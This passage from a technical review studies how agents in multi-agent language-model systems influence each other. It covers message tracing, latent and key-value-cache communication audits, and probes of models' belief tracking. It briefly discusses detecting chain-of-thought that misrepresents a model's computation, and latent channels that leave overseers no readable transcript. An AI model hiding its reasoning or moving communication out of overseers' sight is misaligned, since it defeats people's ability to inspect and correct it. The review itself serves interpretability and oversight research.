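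Changing the text showed more about what mattered in the messages. On the synthetic task with Gemma 3 4B, the receiver was right 89.7% of the time when it got the full message, 90.1% when it got only the facts and reasoning, and 52.2% when it got only the suggested answer. The researchers also sent seven messages supporting the wrong answer to receivers that were initially right. Seven copies of one message changed 6.25% of the answers to the wrong one, compared with 73.19% for seven paraphrases and 95.14% for seven different pieces of evidence. These results would help an analyst choose which part of a message to trace, such as a stated fact instead of the final recommendation.

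Meng and colleagues also use the receiver's activation changes to choose which messages to deliver. On 2Wiki, their selector beat delivering both available messages by 4.4 to 7.2 percentage points. With the same settings, it beat a similar selector that used sender and receiver activations without subtracting the no-message state by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. The changes are therefore useful for prediction, but these results are weak evidence about mechanism.

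### Finding the faulty sentence within a call

After finding the right call, the analyst still has to choose which part of a long reply to examine. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built an attribution graph for each reasoning step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote. They summarised each graph with measures such as how many features were active, how strong they were and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these measures to predict whether the step was correct.

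The classifier was compared with ten other methods, including probes and measures of the model's confidence. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one.

| Task | Graph classifier, AUROC | Best other method, AUROC | Correct steps the classifier flags when it catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
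| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods missed. But on GSM8K, catching nearly all the errors would mean also flagging four in five correct steps, so the classifier is better for ranking sentences by how likely they are to be wrong than for deciding whether a particular one is. The patterns also differed substantially between tasks, and a classifier trained on arithmetic might do badly on an agent's plans or tool calls. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some of the model's faulty reasoning by changing individual features. This is stronger evidence of a cause, though they describe the experiments as exploratory.

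They consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking. Restricting it to a single call reduces the computation, and selecting tokens within the call can reduce it further. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) discard the tokens in each sentence that the model was most certain about. They replace each remaining token with an alternative, regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measure the change in its meaning and in the model's later predictions. They then build a small graph around the tokens with the highest combined scores for importance and uncertainty. They aim to detect written reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation, but an analyst could use the same selection to decide where to look in a faulty call.

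### Multiplying effects across agents

If the analyst finds an important activation in A, she may want to know how much it affects the whole system. In the two-agent example, suppose that changing the activation raises A's probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.8. B's success rate is 0.7 higher after "yes" than after "no", so the system's success rate should rise by

$$0.2\times0.7=0.14.$$

The full calculation agrees, since $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$, compared with 0.62 before. For any set of possible messages $m$, the rule is

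$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(h')]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(h)]=\sum_m\big[p(m\mid h')-p(m\mid h)\big]\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(m)],$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the activation's old and new values and $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds. It requires that A's message be the only path from the activation to the outcome.

Multiplying the effects also takes far fewer runs than measuring the total effect directly. A's network gives the probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 exactly, so the only uncertainty comes from B. With $n$ runs in each arm, the variance of the direct estimate is

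$$\frac{0.62\times0.38+0.76\times0.24}{n}\approx\frac{0.42}{n}.$$

If the analyst instead runs B $n$ times after each word and multiplies the difference by 0.2, the variance is

$$\frac{0.2^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.2\times0.8)}{n}=\frac{0.01}{n}.$$

She therefore needs about 40 times fewer runs for the same precision.

Longer messages are harder to handle because a category such as "yes" can contain different texts. Suppose A's original "yes" messages are half firm and half hesitant, and B succeeds in every run after a firm one and in 80% of runs after a hesitant one. The average is still 90%. If the activation adds only hesitant messages, the new probabilities are 0.3 for a firm "yes", 0.5 for a hesitant one and 0.2 for "no". The success rate is then

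$$0.3\times1+0.5\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.74,$$

a rise of 0.12 instead of 0.14. To avoid this error, the analyst can sample complete messages from A with the activation changed and give those to B.

A second path can reverse the prediction. Suppose A also writes a note in shared memory, which normally says "unchecked". Changing the activation makes A write "checked" every time, and B then skips its own check. This lowers B's success rate after "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves it at 0.2 after "no". The system's success rate becomes

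$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.2=0.52,$$

which is 0.10 lower than before, although the message alone predicted a rise of 0.14.

The −0.10 also cannot be divided uniquely between the two paths, because the effect of each path depends on the state of the other. If the message changes first, it contributes +0.14 and the note contributes $-0.3\times0.8=-0.24$. If the note changes first, it contributes $-0.3\times0.6=-0.18$ and the message contributes $0.2\times0.4=+0.08$, which gives the same total.

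The rule works again if $m$ includes everything that leaves A's call and can reach the outcome. The analyst then samples the message and the note together. She can use a provenance record to find which outputs to include. If she changes the same component in several of A's calls, or in a model that A and B share, she has to account for every path from every changed call.

### The sender's side

*Social Circuits* begins after the sender has written its message. Meng and colleagues record the sender's activations and use them to help select messages, but never change those activations to see how the message would differ. Their experiments therefore can't show which part of the sender's computation put a misleading fact into the message, or whether the same activation would produce similar messages in other conversations.

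To study both A and B, a researcher could change one feature in A, sample many messages, and deliver each to B. For the messages that changed B's answer, she could use the three-run comparison to follow the effect into B's activations. She would have to decide whether to change the feature at one token or throughout A's reply. A change at an early token can alter all the text that follows and which features are active later.

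Even a complete account of A's circuits would explain only part of a particular failure. If A had a 0.4 probability of sending "no", the account could explain why the probability was 0.4 instead of 0.1, but the random draw determined that A sent "no" in this run.

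## Do agents that exchange activations instead of text form one differentiable network?

Agents that exchange activations don't need to sample tokens between them, so an analyst with access to all the weights can compute derivatives from one agent's output back into another agent's network. The chain usually ends where the last agent starts to sample its answer as text. A derivative doesn't show that the receiving agent uses a message's content. Two audits from 2026 found that on standard benchmarks, an agent often does about as well when the message is replaced with one about a different problem.

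These methods grew out of research on single models. In Coconut, a 2024 method by Hao and colleagues, a model reasons by using its last hidden state (the final-layer vector at the newest position) as its next input, instead of sampling a token. A latent message carries such vectors from one model to another.

### Three kinds of latent message

CIPHER, which *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023) introduced for debates between models, stays closest to text. At each position, the sender computes its token probabilities as usual but sends the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

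$$m=\sum_v p(v)\,e_v.$$

In the two-agent example, B would receive $0.6\,e_{\text{yes}}+0.4\,e_{\text{no}}$, so the number 0.6 reaches B. Different models can communicate this way if they share a vocabulary, because the software can average the receiver's embeddings instead of the sender's. On GSM8K, CIPHER's accuracy was 0.5% to 3.5% higher than that of text debates, depending on the model.

Other systems send hidden activations. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes Interlat, which places the sender's last hidden states between two marker tokens in the receiver's input. A small trained network, called an adapter, first rescales and transforms them. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training by calculating a rotation that maps the sender's final-layer vectors into the receiver's input space. Ramesh and Li (2025) instead combine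 an activation from one model with an activation at an intermediate layer of a second model, which then finishes its forward pass.

The third kind of message consists of cached keys and values. In each attention layer, the network turns the vector at every position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $t$, it compares the query with the keys of all positions so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

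$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software saves them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. As *Agent Primitives* (2026) points out, the model's next tokens depend on earlier positions only through this cache. An agent that receives another agent's cache can therefore attend to that agent's context without reading any text.

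LatentMAS, by Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, combines caches with reasoning in the style of Coconut. In its sequential version, four copies of one model work as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. It takes up to 80 latent steps. In each step, the software multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W_a$ and feeds $hW_a$ back in as the next input. The matrix makes the result resemble an ordinary token embedding.
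3. The software places the planner's keys and values in front of the critic's own, in every layer.
4. The critic and the refiner repeat these steps, and the solver writes the answer as text.

Copies of one model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a learned conversion, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) trains a projector to convert the cache and a module to merge the result into the receiver's cache.

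All these messages leave a path for derivatives, but each path can have gaps:

| Message | Where it enters the receiver | Path for derivatives | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER's averaged embeddings | Input | Through the sender's token probabilities | The decision to end the message |
| Interlat's hidden states | Input, after an adapter | Through the adapter | Tokens that the sender samples while producing the states |
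| Ramesh and Li's activations | An intermediate layer | Through the function that combines the activations | Tokens that either model samples |
| LatentMAS's caches | Attention in every layer | Through the caches and latent steps | None before the solver's first sampled token |
| C2C's converted caches | Attention, after a projector | Through the projector | Tokens that the sender samples first |

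### Where the derivative stops

Let $g(p)$ be B's success rate when CIPHER sends a mixture with a share $p$ of "yes". The derivative of this rate with respect to A's score for "yes" is $0.24\,g'(0.6)$. Unlike in relaxed sampling, the mixture is the message itself, so this derivative is exact no matter how B responds to it. But $g(0.6)$ may differ from the 62% success rate of the system that sends words.

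Gradients have a subtler gap when the sender samples tokens before sending its hidden state. Suppose A writes "yes" and then sends its state. Backpropagation can measure how an activation affects that state with "yes" held fixed, but it misses the possibility that changing the activation could make A write "no" and send a very different state.

LatentMAS avoids this because nothing before the solver involves sampling. For an answer of one token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, ordinary backpropagation gives the exact derivative of the success rate with respect to any activation $h$ in the planner. For a longer answer $y$ with outcome $R(y)$, the analyst again needs the score-function estimator:

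$$\nabla_h\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla_h\log p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},C(h)\big)\Big],$$

where $C(h)$ is the cache that reaches the solver. With text messages, the sum covered only the sender's own tokens. Here it covers every token the solver writes, so the analyst also needs the solver's weights. On AIME 2024, LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B still wrote about 9,000 tokens per problem. Since the estimator's variance often grows with the number of sampled tokens, the latent version could give a noisier estimate than a text system whose planner writes a 500-token plan.

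Tools still interrupt the path because they need text. Different architectures are less of an obstacle once someone has trained a projector, since the projector is differentiable. Compression can also interrupt the path. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a method that makes caches five to six times smaller by storing their numbers less precisely, and this rounding blocks derivatives as a test suite does.

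Memory is the main practical limit. At 16-bit precision, Qwen3-8B stores

$$2\times36\times8\times128\times2\text{ bytes}\approx147\text{ kB}$$

for each position: a key and a value in each of 36 layers, with eight sets of 128 numbers at two bytes per number. A cache with 544 positions takes about 80 MB, while the corresponding text would take a few kilobytes. The cache also grows as each agent adds its own states and passes everything on, as *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes. Backpropagation has to store or recompute many more intermediate values than the cache holds. With 40 latent steps for each of three agents, it passes through more than 4,000 layers in sequence. *Thought Blocks* (2026) shortens this chain by training a writer to produce the outgoing cache directly, without the latent steps.

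*Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffMAS as end-to-end training across agents. DiffMAS uses the same four roles as LatentMAS and trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. In the paper's equations, gradients flow through every agent, but in its overview of the method, the earlier agents build the cache without gradient updates and only the final agent's adapters learn. If the overview is accurate, DiffMAS trains the final agent to read latent messages better but does not train the earlier agents to write better ones.

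The results don't settle which description is right. With Qwen3-8B, DiffMAS answered 60.1% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, compared with 45.5% for LatentMAS. Much of that gain came from training in general, since text agents built on a model fine-tuned with the same data reached 53.5%. On AIME 2024, DiffMAS and the fine-tuned text agents both scored 76.7%.

### Testing whether the receiver uses the message

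A derivative can show which of several thousand numbers in a message would change the answer, but not what those numbers mean or how the receiver would have done with a different message or none. Researchers studying agents that invent their own signals had already encountered this problem. Lowe and colleagues (2019) distinguished positive signalling, where a message depends on the sender's state, from positive listening, where the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. An agent can signal without anyone listening, and a receiver can react to any message, whatever it contains.

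Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted these ideas in July 2026 to audit LatentMAS. They gave the receiver one of four message settings and kept everything else fixed:

- no message;
- a message that the sender produced for a different problem in the same test set, with roughly the same length;
- a message that the receiver produced for itself, using the same amount of computation;
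- the real message for the current problem.

Five measures compare these settings:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and a fact about the sender, mainly whether the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the real message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the real message and with one for another problem |
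| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the real message and with one for another problem |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the real message and with the receiver's own |

If $U$ is accuracy, the overall effect of communication splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{none}}=(U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}})+(U_{\text{real}}-U_{\text{other}}).$$

The first part is the effect of receiving an unrelated message, and the second is the gain attributable to message content. The table gives both in percentage points. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. A run is one attempt at one problem with each kind of message.

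| Task and model | Problems (runs) | Overall effect | Unrelated message | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 (300) | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 (120) | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 (160) | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 (80) | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 (60) | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 (40) | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

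On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, communication seems to have two opposing effects that nearly cancel, and the 95% intervals for both exclude zero. Zhang and Emu don't make this claim for Qwen3-8B, where both effects change sign. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, more than half of the 15-point gain remains when the message is about a different problem. The interval for the effect of the message's content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so this effect might be negligible or account for most of the gain. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, that interval includes zero, as do all the intervals on ARC-Challenge.

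These samples are small. The 10-point gain for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, for example, amounts to a net four problems, each attempted once.

The self-substitution gap is also hard to interpret. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the real message beat the receiver's own by 10 points (interval 2.5 to 20). Zhang and Emu take this as a sign that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. But subtracting the gaps shows that the receiver's own message did no better than no message and about eight points worse than an unrelated one, so the gap may mean that self-generated messages worked badly in this setting. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the gap was −2.00 points, with an interval that includes zero.

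Zhang and Emu measured positive listening by how far each message shifted the receiver's probabilities for its first token. This measure predicted accuracy poorly: some large shifts came without any improvement in accuracy, and MATH-500 accuracy rose even in runs with small shifts. For Qwen3-8B, the first token depended much more on whether there was a message than on which problem the message was about. Zhang and Emu also defined positive signalling but reported no estimate of it.

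### Swapping caches between questions

Cheng, Das and Ramnath published a larger audit, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, in August 2026. They divided the questions into batches of 20 and permuted the caches within each batch so that every question received another question's cache. The original and permuted conditions contain the same caches, so any difference in accuracy must come from whether each question received its own cache.

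They first checked that the test could detect communication. The sender was given four made-up pairs of names and code words, and the receiver had to identify the name paired with a given word, which it couldn't do without the sender's cache. With that cache, using LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three repetitions. With caches from a list that didn't contain the answer, it got 23% to 25% right, about chance for four options. With another question's cache, it chose the answer that matched that question's list about 64% of the time, so it was clearly using the cache's content. Results were similar for four other models, though Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only 84% to 86% with the right cache.

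On ordinary benchmarks, the receiver could solve the problem from the question alone, and the right cache hardly helped. The next table applies Zhang and Emu's decomposition to the accuracies Cheng and colleagues report, which are averaged over five repetitions of 500 questions. MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

| Task and model | Overall effect | Unrelated cache | Content (90% interval) |
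|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.60 | −3.12 | +1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +0.64 | +0.64 | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −7.36 | −7.56 | +0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | −0.04 | +0.32 | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |
| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | +11.00 | +10.60 | +0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |

For these five cases and two with Qwen3-14B, Cheng and colleagues concluded that the content effect lies within 2.8 points of zero, a limit they chose because Zou and colleagues claim an average gain of 2.8% over text agents. A smaller benefit remains possible, and Zou and colleagues claim only a smaller benefit on some tasks. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the audit detected no benefit but couldn't establish the same bound.

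Both audits concluded that accuracy alone can't show what a latent message contributes. In both, an unrelated message lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K and the right content recovered some of the loss, although both effects were smaller in the August audit. The August audit didn't support July's negative content effect for Qwen3-8B, which may have been noise in a sample of 60 problems. The results differ most on ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-4B, where communication lowered accuracy by 0.63 points in July and 7.36 in August. The reason is unclear because the audits used different questions and the July sample was small. Cheng and colleagues didn't test MATH-500, where Zhang and Emu found the largest gains.

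On the name-and-word task, the permutation test gave weaker results for two other systems than for LatentMAS. KVComm sends the keys and values from only some layers, here 11 of 36. The right cache consistently raised its accuracy, from about 23% to 32%, but this was far below LatentMAS's perfect score. For C2C, with a Qwen2.5-7B sender and a Qwen3-8B receiver, the effect of the right cache was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three repetitions, so the test detected no transfer of the private information. The C2C result covers one released configuration, and Cheng and colleagues don't claim that C2C's published gains are spurious. But it shows that a path for derivatives can exist without carrying useful content.

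Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, found that a message's content had a large effect on accuracy in another setting where the receiver needed help. Their models repeatedly revise a whole draft instead of writing one token at a time. Each question required two facts, and each agent had one. Accuracy was 80.8% with the right four-vector message and 46.8% with a message from another question.

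### Why an unrelated message can change accuracy

Adding any cache changes the receiver's attention, even if every number in the cache is zero. A zero key has a score of 0, which gives it a weight of $e^0=1$ before normalisation. If the receiver's own positions have a total weight of $S$, adding $n$ zeroed positions multiplies the attention output by

$$\frac{S}{S+n}.$$

With $S=300$ and $n=100$, the output shrinks by a quarter. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy on MedQA was 3.7 points lower with a zeroed cache than with no cache.

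A real cache from the wrong question can also help, because it still contains instructions and examples of the kind of text the task requires. On MedQA, the scoring software could not read 554 of 2,500 answers when the receiver had no cache, compared with 34 when it had the cache from the right question, and it counted these answers as wrong. Among readable answers, accuracy was higher without a cache (82% compared with 76%), although the unreadable answers may have come from harder questions. Much of the cache's 11-point benefit could therefore come from helping the receiver finish an answer in the expected format.

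An unrelated cache can mislead a receiver by supplying the wrong facts, as the name-and-word test showed. But even a cache from the right question can disrupt a receiver that has not been trained to read latent messages. In an example from Yu and colleagues, LatentMAS received a question about rectangular boxes inside a sphere, but its solver began working on a problem about a tetrahedron and ended in repeated, meaningless words.

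### Gradients in exchange for a transcript

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS, which uses latent communication, ran about four times as fast as text agents on average and wrote 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. These savings don't depend on whether the receiver needs the content. The accuracy claims are weaker. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, Zou and colleagues report 93.8% accuracy for LatentMAS and 81.1% for a single model. On a different set of GSM8K questions, Cheng and colleagues got 93.0% from a single model by giving it the solver's prompt and no cache. Much of the reported advantage over a single model may therefore come from the prompt.

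Losing the transcript is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain a system's behaviour. METR's investigators could follow assignments from one agent to another because the agents wrote them in words. Resampling a sentence and labelling the faulty step in a log also require text. In the tetrahedron example, nobody can read the planner's message to see whether the mistake started there. However, the analyst gains an exact derivative up to the first sampled token and the ability to patch parts of a message. Zhang and Emu propose a patching test that starts with the message for another problem, restores selected layers or positions from the real one, and measures how much of the real message's effect returns.

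Patching can also correct a mistaken idea of what the message contains. LatentMAS's caches contain the earlier agents' prompts as well as their latent steps. When Cheng and colleagues used a version that passes on only the newest latent steps, accuracy on the name-and-word test fell from 100% to about 3.5%. This suggests that the private facts travelled mainly in the cached prompts, not in the latent steps. However, only about 19% of the answers were readable, so the test isn't clean.

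Some latent messages are easier to put into words than others. An analyst can list the tokens and weights in a CIPHER message, such as 60% "yes" and 40% "no". Zou and colleagues have a debug mode that converts LatentMAS's latent steps into text. They also found that, on 300 MedQA questions, the vectors from these steps occupied nearly the same region as the embeddings of text agents' answers. Two vectors in the same region can still affect the receiver differently, and a fluent translation could leave out whatever determined the answer.

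A translation is also likely to be incomplete if latent steps carry as much information as their designers believe. Under an assumption about how models represent information, Zou and colleagues calculate that one latent step of Qwen3-8B can hold up to 377 tokens of text, so writing out forty steps could take about 15,000 tokens. This figure is an upper limit, and the audits suggest that receivers often use little of that capacity.

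One way to test a translation of a latent message is to send it to the receiver in place of the message and compare the answers. In an experiment of this kind, which Cheng and colleagues discuss, Zou and colleagues kept the latent reasoning but passed on only the last 128 tokens of decoded text. Accuracy on GSM8K was 85.5%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary text agents. The 128-token limit could explain the difference, so the experiment doesn't show how much the decoding itself lost.

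## Do language models represent what other agents believe and intend?

When agent A writes "the invoice is genuine", agent B's network could encode this as a fact about the invoice or as evidence of what A believes and wants. If B's activations encode A's beliefs or plans, an analyst with B's weights can study part of the link between the two agents by examining B alone, even if A is a commercial model that returns only text. She can read what B encodes about A, change it, and see whether B acts differently.

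The structure of the system graph limits what she can find. When agents exchange only text, the tokens in B's context $c_B$ determine B's activations $h_B$. Once the analyst knows the context, A's activations $h_A$ tell her nothing more about them:

$$p(h_B\mid c_B,h_A)=p(h_B\mid c_B).$$

B's network can therefore represent A's state only by inferring it from the text and what it learned in training about agents like A. If A writes "genuine" sincerely in one run and as a lie in another, but B reads exactly the same text both times, B's activations will be the same.

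### A story about milk

Most research on this question uses the false-belief task from developmental psychology. In one version, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, the correct answer about her belief is oat milk, even though the pitcher now contains almond milk. In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap and correctly believes the pitcher contains almond milk.

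Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave such stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, each followed by a statement like "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the main character believed it. The truth probes were accurate for many heads. Most of the belief probes did no better than a baseline, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

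The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to the outputs of the most informative heads. The vector pointed towards "the character believes this, and it is false". They also steered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives accuracy on questions about the character's belief.

| Model and added vector | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions of a story correct |
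|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief | 63% | 74% | 38% |

These activations affect the answers, but the vector might just favour answers that contradict reality. That would help on false-belief stories and hurt on true-belief ones. The DeepSeek results fit this explanation, since the share of stories answered correctly in both versions hardly changed. Mistral's rise from 31% to 58% is better evidence that steering helped it distinguish the two versions. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the loss on true-belief stories to answers in an invalid format. They also applied the vector to a different task, predicting what a character with a false belief would do, and Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40%.

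Steering can also change more than the intended concept. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 belief questions from the same benchmark and raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. After steering, probes for 45 kinds of cognitive activity detected more activity associated with perceiving emotion and less associated with questioning. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional processing mediates the improvement, but comparing activations before and after steering doesn't establish this. Because steering changed these other activities too, the higher score is weak evidence for a specific representation of belief.

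### How the network looks up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

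The researchers found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. The network puts one copy of a reference next to information that it may need later, and another copy at the later token that needs the information. In attention, the first copy contributes to a key and the second to a query. The two match, so the later token attends to the earlier one and retrieves the information. For the question about Carla, this works as follows:

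1. The network marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. The markers for characters and objects are at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the character's and object's markers to the token for the drink. In layers 33 to 38, the "coffee" token holds the information that the second character and the second object go with the second drink.
3. The question names Carla and the cup, and the network copies their markers to the final token. Attention matches them with the markers at "coffee" and retrieves the marker for "second drink".
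4. This marker stays at the final token through about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses it to find the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

The best evidence comes from patching the final token. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They copied the final token's activation from this story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the activation at those middle layers contains the position "first drink" instead of a word, because the first drink in the original story is beer.

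Other patches located the earlier steps. The researchers swapped the order of a story's two sentences, then replaced the original story's activations at the drink tokens with those from the swapped version. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer to the other drink. Patching the character and object tokens in layers 20 to 34 also switched it, as long as the activations at the drink tokens stayed fixed.

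Adding a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the answer about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee" and adds another lookback. Copying this sentence's activations at layers 10 to 23 into a story where Bob can't see Carla produced the same change. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither set of activations was enough alone, but copying both worked, as one would expect if the two copies of a reference have to match. Prakash and colleagues think the network retrieves the observed character's marker, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to settle this.

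In the basic stories, the character's belief is just the drink he or she poured, so the model could use the first two lookbacks to answer any question about who did what. The visibility lookback is closer to reasoning about belief. The prompt also stated the rules for what each character can know, and the patching experiments used only stories the model answered correctly. Most of the smaller models tested struggled with the task.

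### Keeping belief apart from reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a language model separates a belief from a fact about the same object. In a typical prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is really red. They searched 7-billion-parameter models from three families for small activation subspaces whose contents, when copied from one prompt to another, would change the model's answer.

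One subspace holds the colour but doesn't mark it as a belief. After being trained to change answers about Anna's belief, it was 89% to 95% as effective at changing answers about reality. Other subspaces, at the position of the question, determine whether the model reports the belief or the fact. Copying one of these subspaces from another prompt switches the answer between blue and red without bringing over the other prompt's colour.

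A model could pass many belief tests by following surface cues, such as repeating the last colour mentioned or the only one in the text, so the prompts contain two colours in random order. On a task about which painter a character saw, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether that painter acted first or last. The 7-billion-parameter models solved the task in either order. The prompts still follow a small set of templates, which Steele and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

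Their comparison of stated and inferred beliefs is especially relevant to messages between agents. When the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, changing what the character saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, the same kind of change had almost no effect. A message in which agent A reports its own belief to agent B resembles a stated belief. If the result carries over, B's network may store A's claim even when the context suggests that A never saw the evidence. But the prompts had a reliable narrator, and B might treat a self-interested partner differently.

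Small changes in wording can still alter the results. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that verbs such as "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character even when the character's belief was true. Olmo2 13B also had trouble keeping characters apart, as its answers about a character who always knew an object's true location depended on what another character knew.

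The internal representations have a similar weakness. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise a study by Bortoletto and colleagues in which probes for the truth gave fairly stable results, but probes for another character's belief were sensitive to prompt changes that shouldn't matter. A belief probe that works on one set of stories may therefore fail on real messages, which vary much more.

### From characters to partners

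*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on games with hidden information instead of stories. In repeated two-choice games, the model has to infer its opponent's fixed strategy from past moves. In a poker variant, other language models hold private cards. In a social-deduction game called The Chameleon, one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide this.

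The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations just before it acted. In four of five comparisons, the probes recovered the hidden information more accurately than the model did when asked directly. To check whether the probes were making the inferences themselves, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on the raw moves. This predictor was nearly as accurate as the probes at recovering the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a tally of past moves, but it stayed near chance when identifying the opponent's type required more complicated reasoning. The activations therefore contained some inferences that a linear probe couldn't have made from the moves alone.

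These representations had a weak effect on behaviour. In the two-choice games, steering the model towards a particular belief about its opponent moved its play closer to how it plays against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The figure was near chance for gpt-oss in poker. It was also near chance in The Chameleon, possibly because the researchers had to construct the steering vector differently for that game.

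A model can also fail to use decodable information. In about 95% of the two-choice games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best response to the decoded belief. Changes in the decoded beliefs also followed Bayes' rule less closely over time, and by round 10 of these games the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value.

Other studies find a similar gap between representing a partner and acting on the representation. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent communicative intent more reliably than they act on it. To guard against surface cues, the study matches the wording of its examples, tests its probes on unfamiliar phrasings and compares them with a classifier that uses only which words occur. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents negotiating over a car often identified the other side's priorities early but didn't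 reliably gain an advantage from this. Conversely, *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests models against opponents whose beliefs are known and finds that better play doesn't imply reliable belief tracking.

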